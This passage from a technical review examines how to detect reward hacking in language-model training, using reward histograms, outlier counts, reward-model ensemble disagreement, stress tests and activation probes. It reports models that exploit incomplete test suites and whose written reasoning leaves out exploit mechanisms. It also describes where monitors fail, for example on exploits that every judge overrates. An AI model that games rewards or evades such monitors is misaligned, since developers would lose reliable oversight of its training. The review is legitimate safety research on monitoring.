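In the running example, the dip of the true distribution is half the probability that must be moved from the top of the second peak into the valley to make the two level. At an exploit share of 15 per cent, about 3 per cent of the probability must be moved, so the dip is about 0.015. With 1,000 outputs, the test would therefore succeed in roughly half of samples only once about 15 per cent of outputs are exploits. The same rough calculation gives the other rows below.

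| Outputs scored | Exploit share the dip test needs | Distance to the switch | Distance if someone read the same outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 28% | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | about 15% | 0.35 | 1.16 |
| 10,000 | about 6% | 0.55 | 1.62 |

With 1,000 outputs, the dip test gives a later warning than waiting for variance to triple, which gives a lead of 0.47. rlwatch uses at most 200 scores, and with that many a dip test would detect exploits only once they made up more than a quarter of outputs. The test doesn't require anyone to read the outputs, so scoring 10,000 of them may take less effort than carefully reading 200.

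Di Martino and colleagues report much better detection, but on easier cases. In a simulation, the test found two peaks in 97 per cent of samples of only 20 to 50 values. The two groups were eight standard deviations apart, and the smaller one already made up 30 per cent of the total.

They also propose a correction that would be harmful in reward monitoring, where a tiny second peak may be the exploit. They worry that very large samples make the test react to trivial second peaks, and they illustrate this with two similar distributions that each have a tiny one. The test misses it in 1,000 values and detects it in 100,000. They propose averaging the result over many small subsamples, after which both distributions count as one-peaked. This is sensible for a study of political opinion, where a tiny part of the population hardly affects the overall result.

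### Counting outliers instead

If the distribution of honest scores is already known, counting unusually high scores can work much better. In the running example, about 1 in 32,000 honest outputs has a score more than 4 above the honest average, compared with 84 per cent of exploits. Flagging every such score in a sample of 1,000 outputs gives a lead of about 1.13, nearly as good as reading them all and recognising every exploit.

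As with variance, a long upper tail of honest scores causes false alarms. If those scores followed an exponential distribution with the same variance, nearly 7 honest outputs in 1,000 would pass the same mark before optimisation. Fitting two normal curves to the scores can also cause false alarms. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), which looks for two size classes in animal ornaments, notes that two curves will generally fit a single skewed group better than one does. The dip test avoids this mistake because it requires a valley between the groups, but the exploit is already common by the time the valley is deep enough to measure.

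### Peaks without exploits, and exploits without peaks

An exploit that scores the same as honest work leaves a single peak in reward, however common it becomes. Li and colleagues showed that gradient training can still spread such an exploit. An exploit that scores only slightly differently is almost as hard to detect from the reward distribution. If the rest of the score in Wang and colleagues' experiments was roughly normal and unaffected by the exploit, the 0.5 bonus could produce two peaks only where the standard deviation of that remainder was below 0.25.

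In these cases, the behaviour may still form two clusters, for instance if exploiting outputs are much shorter or call different tools. But someone has to choose the features to cluster on, and a poor choice will group outputs by topic or language instead.

Legitimate differences in style can produce two peaks even without an exploit. Suppose a model answers some questions in a sentence and others with full working, and the reward model gives higher scores to full working. The scores can then form two peaks even if both kinds of answer are correct. As optimisation strengthens, the higher-scoring style becomes more common, just as an exploit would, so growth in the second peak does not show which of the two it contains.

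Some reward distributions have two peaks by design. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training models that answer questions about images. One of its stress tests gave a reward of +5 for a fixed refusal phrase and −1 for any other output. The average reward is then −1 plus six times the share of outputs that use the phrase, so a histogram adds no information beyond the average. The same is true of any pass/fail reward, because every score is either 0 or 1.

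Pooling scores across prompts can create two peaks when there is no exploit and hide them when there is one. If half the prompts are easy and half are hard, with average scores 4 apart and a spread of 1 within each half, the pooled scores have two clear peaks even without an exploit. If the prompts' average scores instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the standard deviation of each route's pooled scores in the running example rises from 1 to about 3.2. The gap of 5 between the routes is then only 1.6 standard deviations. Two peaks require a gap of more than 2, so the pooled scores have a single peak at any exploit share.

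Subtracting each prompt's average score before pooling removes most of this variation. The average under the starting policy is safer to use than the current one, because it was computed before the exploit spread. If the exploit has taken over completely on some prompts and not on others, the current scores form one peak within every prompt, and subtracting the current averages erases the difference between the two groups. Exploitation does vary with the prompt. With a reward that scored mainly the form of the output, the smallest model in Yao and colleagues' study exploited it on 42.6 per cent of clear-cut safety questions and 48.1 per cent of ambiguous ones.

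A single narrow peak late in training does not rule out a switch, and neither does low variance, because a completed switch can produce both. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models often give almost identical scores to all the responses to one prompt, especially late in training, when the responses have become more alike.

### Coexistence at a first-order transition

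The way physicists interpret two-peaked histograms helps with the question of timing. They simulate a material at a fixed temperature, record its energy many times and plot the distribution. *Monte Carlo simulation of a two-dimensional continuum Coulomb gas* explains that, close to a first-order transition, this distribution has one peak in each phase and a minimum between them. The system spends some of its time in each phase and very little in between, because mixed configurations are improbable.

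Two peaks in one small system are not enough to identify a first-order transition. *Simulations in statistical physics and biology* describes the method of Lee and Kosterlitz, which estimates the barrier between the two states from the height of the peaks relative to the valley, then compares the barrier across system sizes. The barrier grows with system size at a first-order transition but stays the same at a continuous one.

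Mataragkas, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *First-order phase transitions in the three-dimensional Blume-Capel ferromagnet*, show why the comparison is needed. They simulated cubic grids with up to 34 sites per side, where each site has a spin pointing up or down, or no spin. Well inside the first-order region, the valley between the two peaks of the histograms deepened as the grid grew. Close to the point where the transition becomes continuous, the histograms still had two peaks, but the valley was shallow and hardly changed with grid size.

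For a language model, output length corresponds to system size. At the switch in the running example, each peak is about 11 times as high as the valley. With outputs ten times longer, the ratio is about 2 × 10¹³. A monitor could therefore compare tasks of different lengths to check whether two behaviours are separate routes. The clearer separation would not give an earlier warning, because the switch is also faster when outputs are longer.

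The second peak consists of outputs that already take the exploit route. In the running example, the honest peak moves up steadily with β and keeps its width. Apart from this steady shift, only the share of outputs under it changes. Honest outputs show no sign of getting worse before they lose their majority. Bimodality is thus an indirect way of counting exploits, and its lead time depends on how small a group of exploits the monitor can detect.

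In actual training, the second peak may appear even later than it does in the tilted distribution. Mataragkas and colleagues had to change how their simulation weighted configurations, because an ordinary simulation would cross between coexisting phases exponentially rarely. A policy that learns from its own samples faces a similar obstacle. If it never samples the exploit, its reward histogram keeps one peak even when the tilted distribution at the same β has two.

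The comparison with physics also assumes equilibrium, but a model in the middle of training is not in equilibrium. *Phase transitions in a lattice population model* applies the Lee–Kosterlitz method to a simulated population that is also out of equilibrium, and claims to follow the method only in spirit. The same caution seems right for models in training.

### Flickering between two states

Flickering, unlike coexistence in a histogram, depends on the order of events. Random disturbances may repeatedly push a lake or a climate near a tipping point into its other stable state, and it returns each time before eventually changing for good. These temporary early visits can give advance warning of the lasting change.

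Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a neural network to recognise flickering, using 2,000 artificial time series with flickering and 2,000 without. They tested the network on six simulated systems that were not in its training data, with 300 runs of each system under each of two conditions. In the first condition, the system drifted towards a tipping point and flickered. In the second, the system did not drift, but the random disturbances grew and then subsided, so variance rose with no transition approaching. The network separated the two conditions substantially better than an indicator based on variance in all six systems. The variance indicator did little better than guessing in most of them.

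The results on real records were more mixed. The network detected flickering before the transition in two series of dormouse body temperatures and in a climate record from Ethiopia, but missed it in two other dormouse series. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues also point out that some transitions happen without flickering first, so the method gives no warning of them.

A switch to an exploit probably would not flicker. In the running example, the exploit's share of the tilted distribution only rises. At every β the policy produces some outputs by each route, rather than jumping between the two. Real flickering would require training noise to move the policy's parameters to an exploit-heavy state and back several times. The nearest case is the coding experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), where a model tried to exploit its tests, stopped when this failed, and later tried again with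 more success. However, the model retreated only once, and for an evident reason.

Random variation between small batches can also look like flickering. If 10 per cent of outputs are exploits and each batch holds 16 outputs, about 19 per cent of batches contain no exploit and 21 per cent contain three or more, even though the policy has not changed. The detector was also trained on series of 5,000 to 10,000 points, while exploitation in Wang and colleagues' runs began within 500 steps. A network built for long ecological records would need retraining before anyone could try it on such runs.

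### Outliers in a reward model's internal space

The best-developed evidence on clusters of outputs comes from the internal representations of reward models rather than from the rewards themselves. Before scoring a response, a reward model converts it into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model that learns to keep only the information that predicts human preferences. In this model's internal space, most responses that GPT-4 judged to be exploiting the reward were far from the starting policy's responses.

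*InfoRM* quantifies this with the Cluster Separation Index. The method clusters the trained policy's responses and measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response of the starting policy. The index is the sum of these distances, each multiplied by the number of responses in the cluster. In one run trained with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The paper acknowledges some delay in this monitoring. A rare exploit also adds little to the index until it spreads, because clusters are weighted by size and the clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, treats isolated points as noise.

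A successor by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, scores each response separately by its Mahalanobis distance from the average of the starting policy's responses. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting responses vary little. If the starting responses are roughly normal in this space, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so each response gets a p-value. The monitor reports the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01.

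Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the ordinary reward model supplied the reward, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Because the measure counts outliers, the rise shows when unusual responses appeared, but it is less informative about how early an alarm would come before exploits became the majority.

In the running example, about 10 responses in 1,000 fall below the 0.01 cut-off by chance. An alarm set three standard errors above this level would need about 19, which corresponds to an exploit share of just under 1 per cent if every exploit is an outlier. The lead would then be roughly 0.93, which is much better than the dip test's but below the 1.16 from reading the same outputs. The method could also, in principle, find an exploit that scores no higher than honest work.

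It is much less certain that every exploit would be an outlier. GPT-4 identified the exploits from a list of familiar ones, such as excessive caution, off-target answers and repetitive text, which differ visibly from good responses. A wrong answer that looks right might well lie among the honest responses, because the space preserves the features that predict human approval. A legitimate but novel response could also be mistaken for an exploit, although ordinary responses stayed close to the starting ones in these experiments.

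The result also depends on the special reward model. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's space were more scattered and did not reliably indicate exploitation. Even in the special model's space, measuring straight-line distance or comparing angles did not clearly separate the two groups in the case they examined. A developer could still use the special model only as a monitor while training on another reward, as both papers did for comparison. Miao and colleagues also propose adding the distance to the training objective as a penalty, which gives the policy a direct incentive to find exploits that the monitor would not flag.

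## Disagreement among reward models

A reward model may give a high score to an exploit that looks like good work, and its internal representation of the exploit may be close to those of good responses. A second reward model, trained separately, may not make the same mistake. Ensemble disagreement is the spread of scores that several reward models give the same output. A monitor can compute this spread without anyone reading the output, and could use it to flag an exploit that a reader would have accepted.

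### Why reward models might disagree about an exploit

Growing disagreement among reward models indicates that a policy is moving towards an exploit if two assumptions hold. The first is that exploits lie where a reward model's training data were thin. An ordinary response resembles many that people have rated, so the data largely determine its score, whereas the score of an unusual response depends on how the network extrapolates. The second assumption is that independently trained models extrapolate differently and so make different errors. Optimising against one model would then move the policy towards outputs that this model overrates and the others do not, which would make their scores diverge.

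The best evidence that reward models err differently comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five networks that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and network size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on new examples of the kind they were trained on, but they diverged on outputs that optimisation had selected. Two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues also checked how similarly pairs of models ranked five summaries of the same text, every 2,000 steps during reinforcement learning on a summarisation task. Agreement fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower between models from different pretraining runs.

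This trend is consistent with the argument, but nobody determined when an exploit began in these runs, so the lead time is unknown. Agreement in ranking can also fall harmlessly if the five summaries become more alike, as responses often do late in training, because smaller errors can then reorder them.

Reward models can disagree even when no exploit is involved. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to a plain factual answer about who created Superman. Part of such a spread may be meaningless, because reward models usually learn from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training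 objective to keep scores near zero. A monitor could instead take each model's score and subtract that model's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt.

The premise about thin data is the weaker of the two. If raters tended to prefer longer responses, every reward model trained on their ratings will learn to reward length, and plentiful data will only make the models more consistent in doing so. The argument also does not cover programs that check answers, because their errors come from gaps in their tests rather than from missing training data.

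### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that disagreement can reveal from those it cannot. They call each scoring model a judge. Once the scores are on a common scale, a judge's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an error. (Each judge's constant for the prompt is set aside here.) Suppose there are J judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the averaged score's error is then

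σ²(1/J + ρ(J−1)/J)

This follows from adding up J variances of σ² and J(J−1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by J². Disagreement on a response is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. Its expected value is

σ²(1−ρ)(J−1)/J

The two expressions add up to σ². Each judge's error variance thus splits into a part that survives averaging and a part that shows up as disagreement. For five judges with σ² = 1:

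| Error correlation ρ | Error variance of the averaged score | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

When the correlation between the reward models' errors rises from 0.2 to 0.9, their average score becomes much less reliable, while their disagreement falls to an eighth of what it was. A monitor that treated low disagreement as reassuring would therefore rate the score as more reliable when it had become less so. Adding reward models does not solve this, because the error variance of the average cannot fall below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation and σ² is the error variance of each model.

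The error that remains after averaging matters more when the average score is used to select a response. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average score of the top-scoring response out of K overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the error variance of the averaged score. For the best of 32 responses, this limit is 1.6 when the correlation between the models' errors is 0.2, and 2.5 when it is 0.9.

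They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the error the judges share. Suppose every judge gives confident-sounding responses a bonus of half a point. Those responses might really be half a point better, or tone might be irrelevant and every judge wrong by half a point. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic computed from them, including disagreement, is also the same. The general proof adds any function of the response to its true quality and subtracts the same function from every judge's error, which leaves the scores unchanged.

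Telling the cases apart therefore requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, or an assumption about what the shared error looks like. If the outside measure is noisy, its errors affect the comparison with every judge equally, so they look like an error the judges share. In a simulation where the averaged score's true error variance was 0.625, comparison with one noisy measure gave estimates as high as 1.63. Afrin and Shihab use two outside measures with independent errors and take the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors, which cancels the noise. This gave 0.62 at every noise level, but the simulation made the two measures independent by construction. In practice, an exact answer checker and a held-out reward model are more plausibly independent than two related language models.

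### Monitoring with an ensemble and training on one

In the running example, suppose that training uses one reward model and four others only monitor. Suppose also that an average exploit scores 5 with the training model and 0 with each of the others, so its disagreement is 4. If honest outputs have an average disagreement of 0.2, the average over all outputs doubles when about 5 per cent are exploits. This happens 0.58 units of β before the switch, slightly later than the warning from a doubling of reward variance.

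Checking each output separately works far better. If the exploits divide the models this sharply and honest outputs never do, flagging single outputs gives the same lead as reading them, which is 1.16 for a sample of 1,000. Scoring outputs takes much less work than reading them, so the sample could be increased to 100,000, which would raise the lead to 2.08. In this best case, disagreement gives a much earlier warning than any indicator discussed so far.

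If the policy instead trains on the average of all five models, an exploit that only one model overrates has an advantage of 1 rather than 5, and its switch moves from β ≈ 2.76 to β ≈ 13.8. An exploit that all five overrate keeps its full advantage and still switches at β ≈ 2.76, without any disagreement among the models. Even if it were a thousand times rarer at the start, it would take over at β ≈ 4.14, long before the exploit that only one model overrates. Training on the average therefore removes many exploits, but disagreement cannot reveal most of those that remain.

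### What ensembles catch and miss

Most experiments with ensembles use them to improve the training reward, so they provide indirect evidence of which errors the members share. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in random seed. A much larger "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels and served as the true reward. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the models. When the lowest score is used, an exploit has to score well with all five models. The variance penalty lowers the reward as disagreement grows. In the example above, an exploit with a mean score of 1 and a disagreement of 4 would score −1 with a multiplier of 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues.

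With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty lowered true reward, but the plain mean lowered it when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced the fall in true reward, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be twenty times larger to prevent the fall, and it noticeably reduced performance.

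This design favours ensembles in one respect, because the gold model both wrote the labels and defined true quality, so a systematic bias in the labels could not count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, and found shared errors that survived in every ensemble. Summarisers became too brief when rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when rewarded for quality, and assistants overused stock answer formats. In one example, every reward model gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members shared a pretraining run, but did not prevent these failures.

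Models from different developers can also fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems, with the average verdict of four language models from four families, including the model in training, as the reward. The paper reports a smoother reward than with one evaluator, but with longer training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The experiment did not track the spread of the verdicts, so it does not show whether disagreement rose before accuracy fell.

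*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a more favourable result. It shows that gains on a proxy carry over to the true reward when the two are close on the starting policy's outputs, and derives how fast averaging models from different training runs brings the proxy closer to the true reward. But averaging can only remove errors that vary between runs. Closeness on the starting policy's outputs also protects only weakly against rare exploits. The exploit in the running example has no true value but makes up one in a million of those outputs, so it adds only about 0.005 to the proxy's root-mean-square error.

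### How independent real judges are

Afrin and Shihab's audits of real reward models suggest that shared error is large. They had four reward models from three families score responses from two small language models. The four were worth only about 1.5 independent judges. This figure may be too low, because the audits measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes would count as errors shared by the four. When the panel chose the response it rated highest out of 32, its overestimate of quality was about a third to a half smaller than a single judge's. The quality lost by missing the best response was only 10 to 16 per cent smaller.

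Another of their audits used mathematics problems with known answers, avoiding the need for a noisy outside measure. Averaging five judges' scores picked a correct answer on 10 per cent of 120 test problems, although more than a third had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. This did slightly better than using one judge. Five other selection rules, including taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement, picked a correct answer on between 7.5 and 10.8 per cent of problems, and none was reliably different from the plain average. This does not contradict Coste and colleagues, who found that cautious rules helped most under much stronger selection.

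Outside measures of quality are hardest to find on open-ended prompts, where they would help most. Two held-out reward models from different families ranked responses to the mathematics problems broadly similarly, with a correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21. Afrin and Shihab also derive a statistical guarantee on how far a chosen response can fall short. With 80 pairs of responses, the guarantee was too loose to be informative in any of the 855 cases they tried, and they estimate that a useful version would need around 100,000 pairs.

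A pilot also tested whether disagreement helps choose which prompts to train on. Over three training runs, choosing prompts with high disagreement improved a held-out judge's score by 0.023 compared with choosing at random, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The pilot is too small to show whether the method helps.

### Searching for outputs that divide the models

Developers can search for exploits before training reaches them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy to produce responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The policy's reward is the target's score minus a multiple of the second model's score, provided the target's score is above average for that prompt. Without this condition, the policy could earn a high reward with responses that both models score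 low, and in a test without it the search's success rate fell to zero.

Human raters compared the responses it found with ordinary ones. They confirmed that the target reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100 per cent of cases for the model with 27 billion parameters, 83 per cent for the one with 70 billion and 79 per cent for the one with 340 billion. The faults were often crude, such as a lack of punctuation. Training a policy for too long against the same reward models produced such errors only about 20 per cent of the time.

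The search also shows that disagreement is more informative when it is high. In a set-up with a gold reward model, the correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses from the search, which had far higher disagreement. Small changes in average disagreement during training may therefore carry little information, while extreme disagreement on a single output is a much better reason to inspect it. However, the search responses were chosen to make the models disagree, and an exploit that arises in ordinary training may not produce as much disagreement.

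Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, and repeated the process once. Policies trained on the improved reward model kept getting better for two to three times as many steps as before. The procedure used three times as much computing as standard training. They acknowledge that it can miss responses that every reward model wrongly rates highly. Exploits found for one target model mostly did not work on the others. This is consistent with the models making different errors, but the search had selected for responses that the models scored differently.

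### Forecasting from several signals at once

Abahana comes closest to testing disagreement as an advance signal. The study trained policies roughly the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and compared their responses to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, which gave 1,920 prompt-level transitions. In 127 of them (6.6 per cent), the learned reward rose while an outside judge's score fell, which Abahana counts as reward hacking.

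The forecasting model, a logistic regression on measurements taken before each transition, had an AUC of 0.821, so it would rank a random hacking case above a random non-hacking case 82 per cent of the time. Because hacking was so rare, precision was only 0.167, which means that five in six alarms were false, as noted earlier. The AUC may be lower on a new run, since the training and test data shared prompts and runs.

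Part of the forecast may also reflect ordinary fluctuation in the scores. The strongest predictor was a high previous judge score, and a low previous learned reward also raised the predicted risk. A noisy score that happens to be high will tend to fall next time, and one that happens to be low will tend to rise, so both patterns would appear even if no exploit were developing. The judge rated each response only once, and any fall in its score counted, however small. When Abahana required both scores to change by at least 0.2, hacking cases dropped from 127 to 86.

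The regression included the disagreement between two outside judges and an uncertainty estimate for the reward model. Both had small negative coefficients (−0.210 and −0.163), so higher values slightly lowered the predicted risk. The argument for disagreement as a warning sign implies the opposite, but this result is only weak evidence against that argument, because the regression also included many correlated measurements and Abahana did not test disagreement on its own. The uncertainty estimate came from comparing one reward model's scores while parts of its network were randomly switched off, so it did not measure how independently trained models differ.

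Abahana's comparison of averages with individual prompts is more directly useful. In 3 of 12 training settings, reward rose while the judge's score fell on some individual prompts, but never in the averages. In one of these settings, such hacking transitions made up 9 per cent of prompt-level transitions. Some may be noise in the judge's ratings, but 38 of the 64 prompts had more than one, which suggests that exploitation was concentrated on particular prompts. Averaging reward-model disagreement over all prompts could hide this exploitation in the same way.

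### Stress tests for errors that all judges share

If all judges reward the same irrelevant feature, changing that feature will change all their scores. Suppose five judges each give half a point for headings, whatever the text beneath them. The judges don't disagree about the headings, but removing the headings without changing the text lowers every score by half a point. The test gets around the identification limit because it uses information that isn't in the scores, namely that the edit did not make the answer worse.

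The evaluator stress test in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* uses this idea to detect proxy gaming. For each output, it makes five versions with a different format and the same content, and five that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key points. It computes the share of the total score change that comes from format, and flags the output if this share is too high. Automatic checks reject a reformatted version if its meaning has changed. The false alarm rate rose from 6.2 to 18.3 per cent on outputs whose reformatted versions failed these checks.

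The share is unstable when one of the two changes is negative. In the paper's example of an exploit, reformatting lowers the score by 0.31 and rewriting raises it by 0.12, which gives a share of about 1.6, although it is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. Comparing the two changes directly would avoid this problem.

Tests on language models covered four tasks and 1,200 human-labelled outputs. A detector that combined the stress test with two others had a precision of 74.2 per cent and found 78.6 per cent of the exploits. The same study includes a rare direct comparison with ensemble disagreement, using the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of exploits found. The combined detector scored 0.734, disagreement 0.687, and a detector based only on length 0.534. The advantage over disagreement is modest, and its size is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives the combined detector's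 overall score as 0.763.

The reported early warning had a median of 3 checkpoints out of 10. It is hard to attribute this warning to the stress test, because the alarms described in detail came from another component, which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. The warning was also measured from the point at which people preferred the trained model's outputs less than half the time, and an exploit could have become common well before then.

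Stress tests can expose a shared error only if someone has thought to vary the feature that causes it. To measure this limit, the study assembled 450 exploits that do not depend on format: confident falsehoods, flattering agreement and invented citations. The stress test alone caught 11 to 18 per cent of each kind. Tracking the correlation with human ratings caught 67 to 71 per cent, and adding the other detectors raised this only to 71 to 75 per cent.

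## Internal signs that an exploit is being learned

Every indicator so far uses a policy's outputs or their scores, so it can detect an exploit only after the exploit appears in those outputs. But a model may first have to learn something, such as what its tests fail to check. If it learns this before acting on it, traces inside the network could give an earlier warning.

### Reading a concept from activations

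As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe reads a concept from these numbers. The simplest kind starts from two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without it, and subtracts their average activations:

v = (average of h with the concept) − (average of h without it)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and v is a direction in the space of activations. The score of a new text is the projection v·h/‖v‖, which measures how far its activations lie along that direction.

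The subtraction picks up every systematic difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. For example, *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared activations from high-reward and low-reward answers in search of features of good reasoning. The features it found mostly reflected whether the answer was complete. A classifier that used only the words of the answers separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, which means much of the difference was visible without looking inside the model.

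Closely matched texts reduce this problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) built one direction from passages where a coding agent chose an exploit and another from passages where it declined one. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, apparently because both kinds of passage occur when the agent is about to finish its turn. Subtracting one direction from the other removed the shared part.

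### Accompanying an exploit or preceding it

A probe that scores the policy's current outputs and responds only to exploits gives no more warning than counting the exploits in those outputs, because its average score rises and falls with the exploit share. In the running example, a perfect probe of this kind applied to 1,000 outputs has a lead of 1.16, the same as reading them.

Real probes also flag honest outputs. Suppose a probe flags 5 per cent of honest outputs and 68 per cent of exploits, and the alarm goes off when the share of flagged outputs rises three standard errors above 5 per cent. With 1,000 outputs, the exploit share has to reach 3.3 per cent to trigger the alarm, which leaves a lead of 0.68. With 100,000 outputs, the lead is 1.14. Checking more outputs can therefore make up for most of a probe's imprecision, but only if the rate of false flags stays constant to within about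 0.2 percentage points throughout training.

A signal gives early warning only if it rises while exploits are still too rare to find by reading outputs. In the running example, the exploit's log-odds rise this early, so an internal score that tracked them, or tracked a skill the exploit depends on, could also give early warning. Testing this requires computing the score on a fixed set of inputs, because scores on the policy's own outputs change whenever those outputs do.

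### The PRIME experiment

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran such a test in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME). They use PRIME to mean a learned ability to assess whether a solution is correct, recognise what the proxy will accept, and work out how a solution could pass without doing the task.

They trained their main model, a 14-billion-parameter coding model, with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses. A complete suite measured true reward. An output counted as an exploit if it scored at least 80 per cent on the incomplete suite and below 10 per cent on the complete one.

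The proxy pass rate rose to 86 per cent, while the pass rate on the complete suite peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent. Sustained exploitation, which Beigi and colleagues define as exploits in at least 25 per cent of outputs at two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164. The exploitation rate later approached 65 per cent.

At each checkpoint, they gave the model the same problems and candidate solutions and asked it one direct query per component, without showing it any test results. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5, and their averaged grades agreed with human annotators in 92 per cent of audited cases. The activation probes used the same queries but read the model's activations at the last token of the query, before it began to answer.

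| Component | Onset in direct queries (step) | Onset in activation probes (step) | Lead of queries over sustained exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness assessment | 27 | 22 | 137 steps |
| Recognition of the proxy | 47 | 43 | 117 steps |
| Exploit reasoning | 103 | 96 | 61 steps |

Querying the model also revealed more than reading its written reasoning did. About a third of the exploit mechanisms it described when asked were missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

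To forecast sustained exploitation, Beigi and colleagues combined the three components into one score, the share of a fixed set of exploit examples on which all three answers earned at least 4 out of 5. This score crossed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained exploitation began. Higher scores meant less time remaining, with onset more than 60 steps away at 0.15 and about 20 steps away at 0.55.

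The combined score also helped predict later exploit rates, beyond what the current rate could. Among checkpoints where under 5 per cent of outputs were exploits, the rate 20 steps later was 5 per cent for those with a low score and 37 per cent for those with a high score. Checkpoints that already had a rate of 15 to 30 per cent but a low score reached only 25 per cent.

### Changing the reward and removing the directions

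At step 180, when 40 per cent of outputs were exploits, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. In three copies they repaired two of the three weaknesses. Exploitation moved to the remaining weakness and reached between 49 and 61 per cent within 60 steps. The model's query score for that exploit started to rise 12 to 17 steps before the model began using the exploit more often.

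Another copy was trained on the true reward. Its exploit rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps, and later to 3 per cent, but its combined query score stayed at about 0.73. When the flawed reward was restored after 80 steps, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Only training on a random reward lowered the score, to about 0.15 over 70 steps.

They also removed the three directions from the model's activations. This lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. Removing a direction associated with coding success cut accuracy to 44 per cent, so the effect was fairly specific. But ordinary failures increased, and partly correct solutions that passed the proxy also became rarer, so the model did not simply replace exploits with honest solutions.

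The ablation is good evidence that these directions contribute to exploitation in a model that already exploits, but weaker evidence that they are precursors. A more direct test would be to remove them early in training and see whether this delays the onset of exploitation.

### How strong the PRIME warning is

The combined score crossed its threshold 40 steps before a quarter of outputs were exploits. It crossed at least 56 steps before the switch, since the exploit rate was still 40 per cent at step 180. This lead is much less useful for protecting true reward. The pass rate on the complete suite peaked near step 100, which was the best stopping point, and the combined score crossed its threshold about 24 steps later. Exploit reasoning crossed its own threshold at about the time of the peak. Only the two earliest components crossed theirs clearly before the peak, and they are the least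 specific to exploits.

The most important comparison is between the combined score and reading the model's outputs. In one example from the paper, the model's answer to a problem is already an exploit by step 40. A large enough sample of outputs could therefore have revealed a rare exploit more than 80 steps before the combined score crossed 0.35. Beigi and colleagues compare the score with the exploit rate, but not with the first exploit that a reader would find.

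Their finding that the query score improves on a forecast from the current exploit rate has a related weakness, because they group the rates into wide bins. In the running example, exploit shares of 0.1 and 4 per cent would both count as under 5 per cent, but the first is 1.38 units of β from the switch and the second is 0.64. A more precise measurement of the current rate might recover some of the information that the query score seems to add. So might the step number, since checkpoints with high scores probably came later in training. They also find that the combined score explains 77 per cent of the variation in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. This result is harder to interpret because both quantities rise during training, although the score rose about 45 steps earlier.

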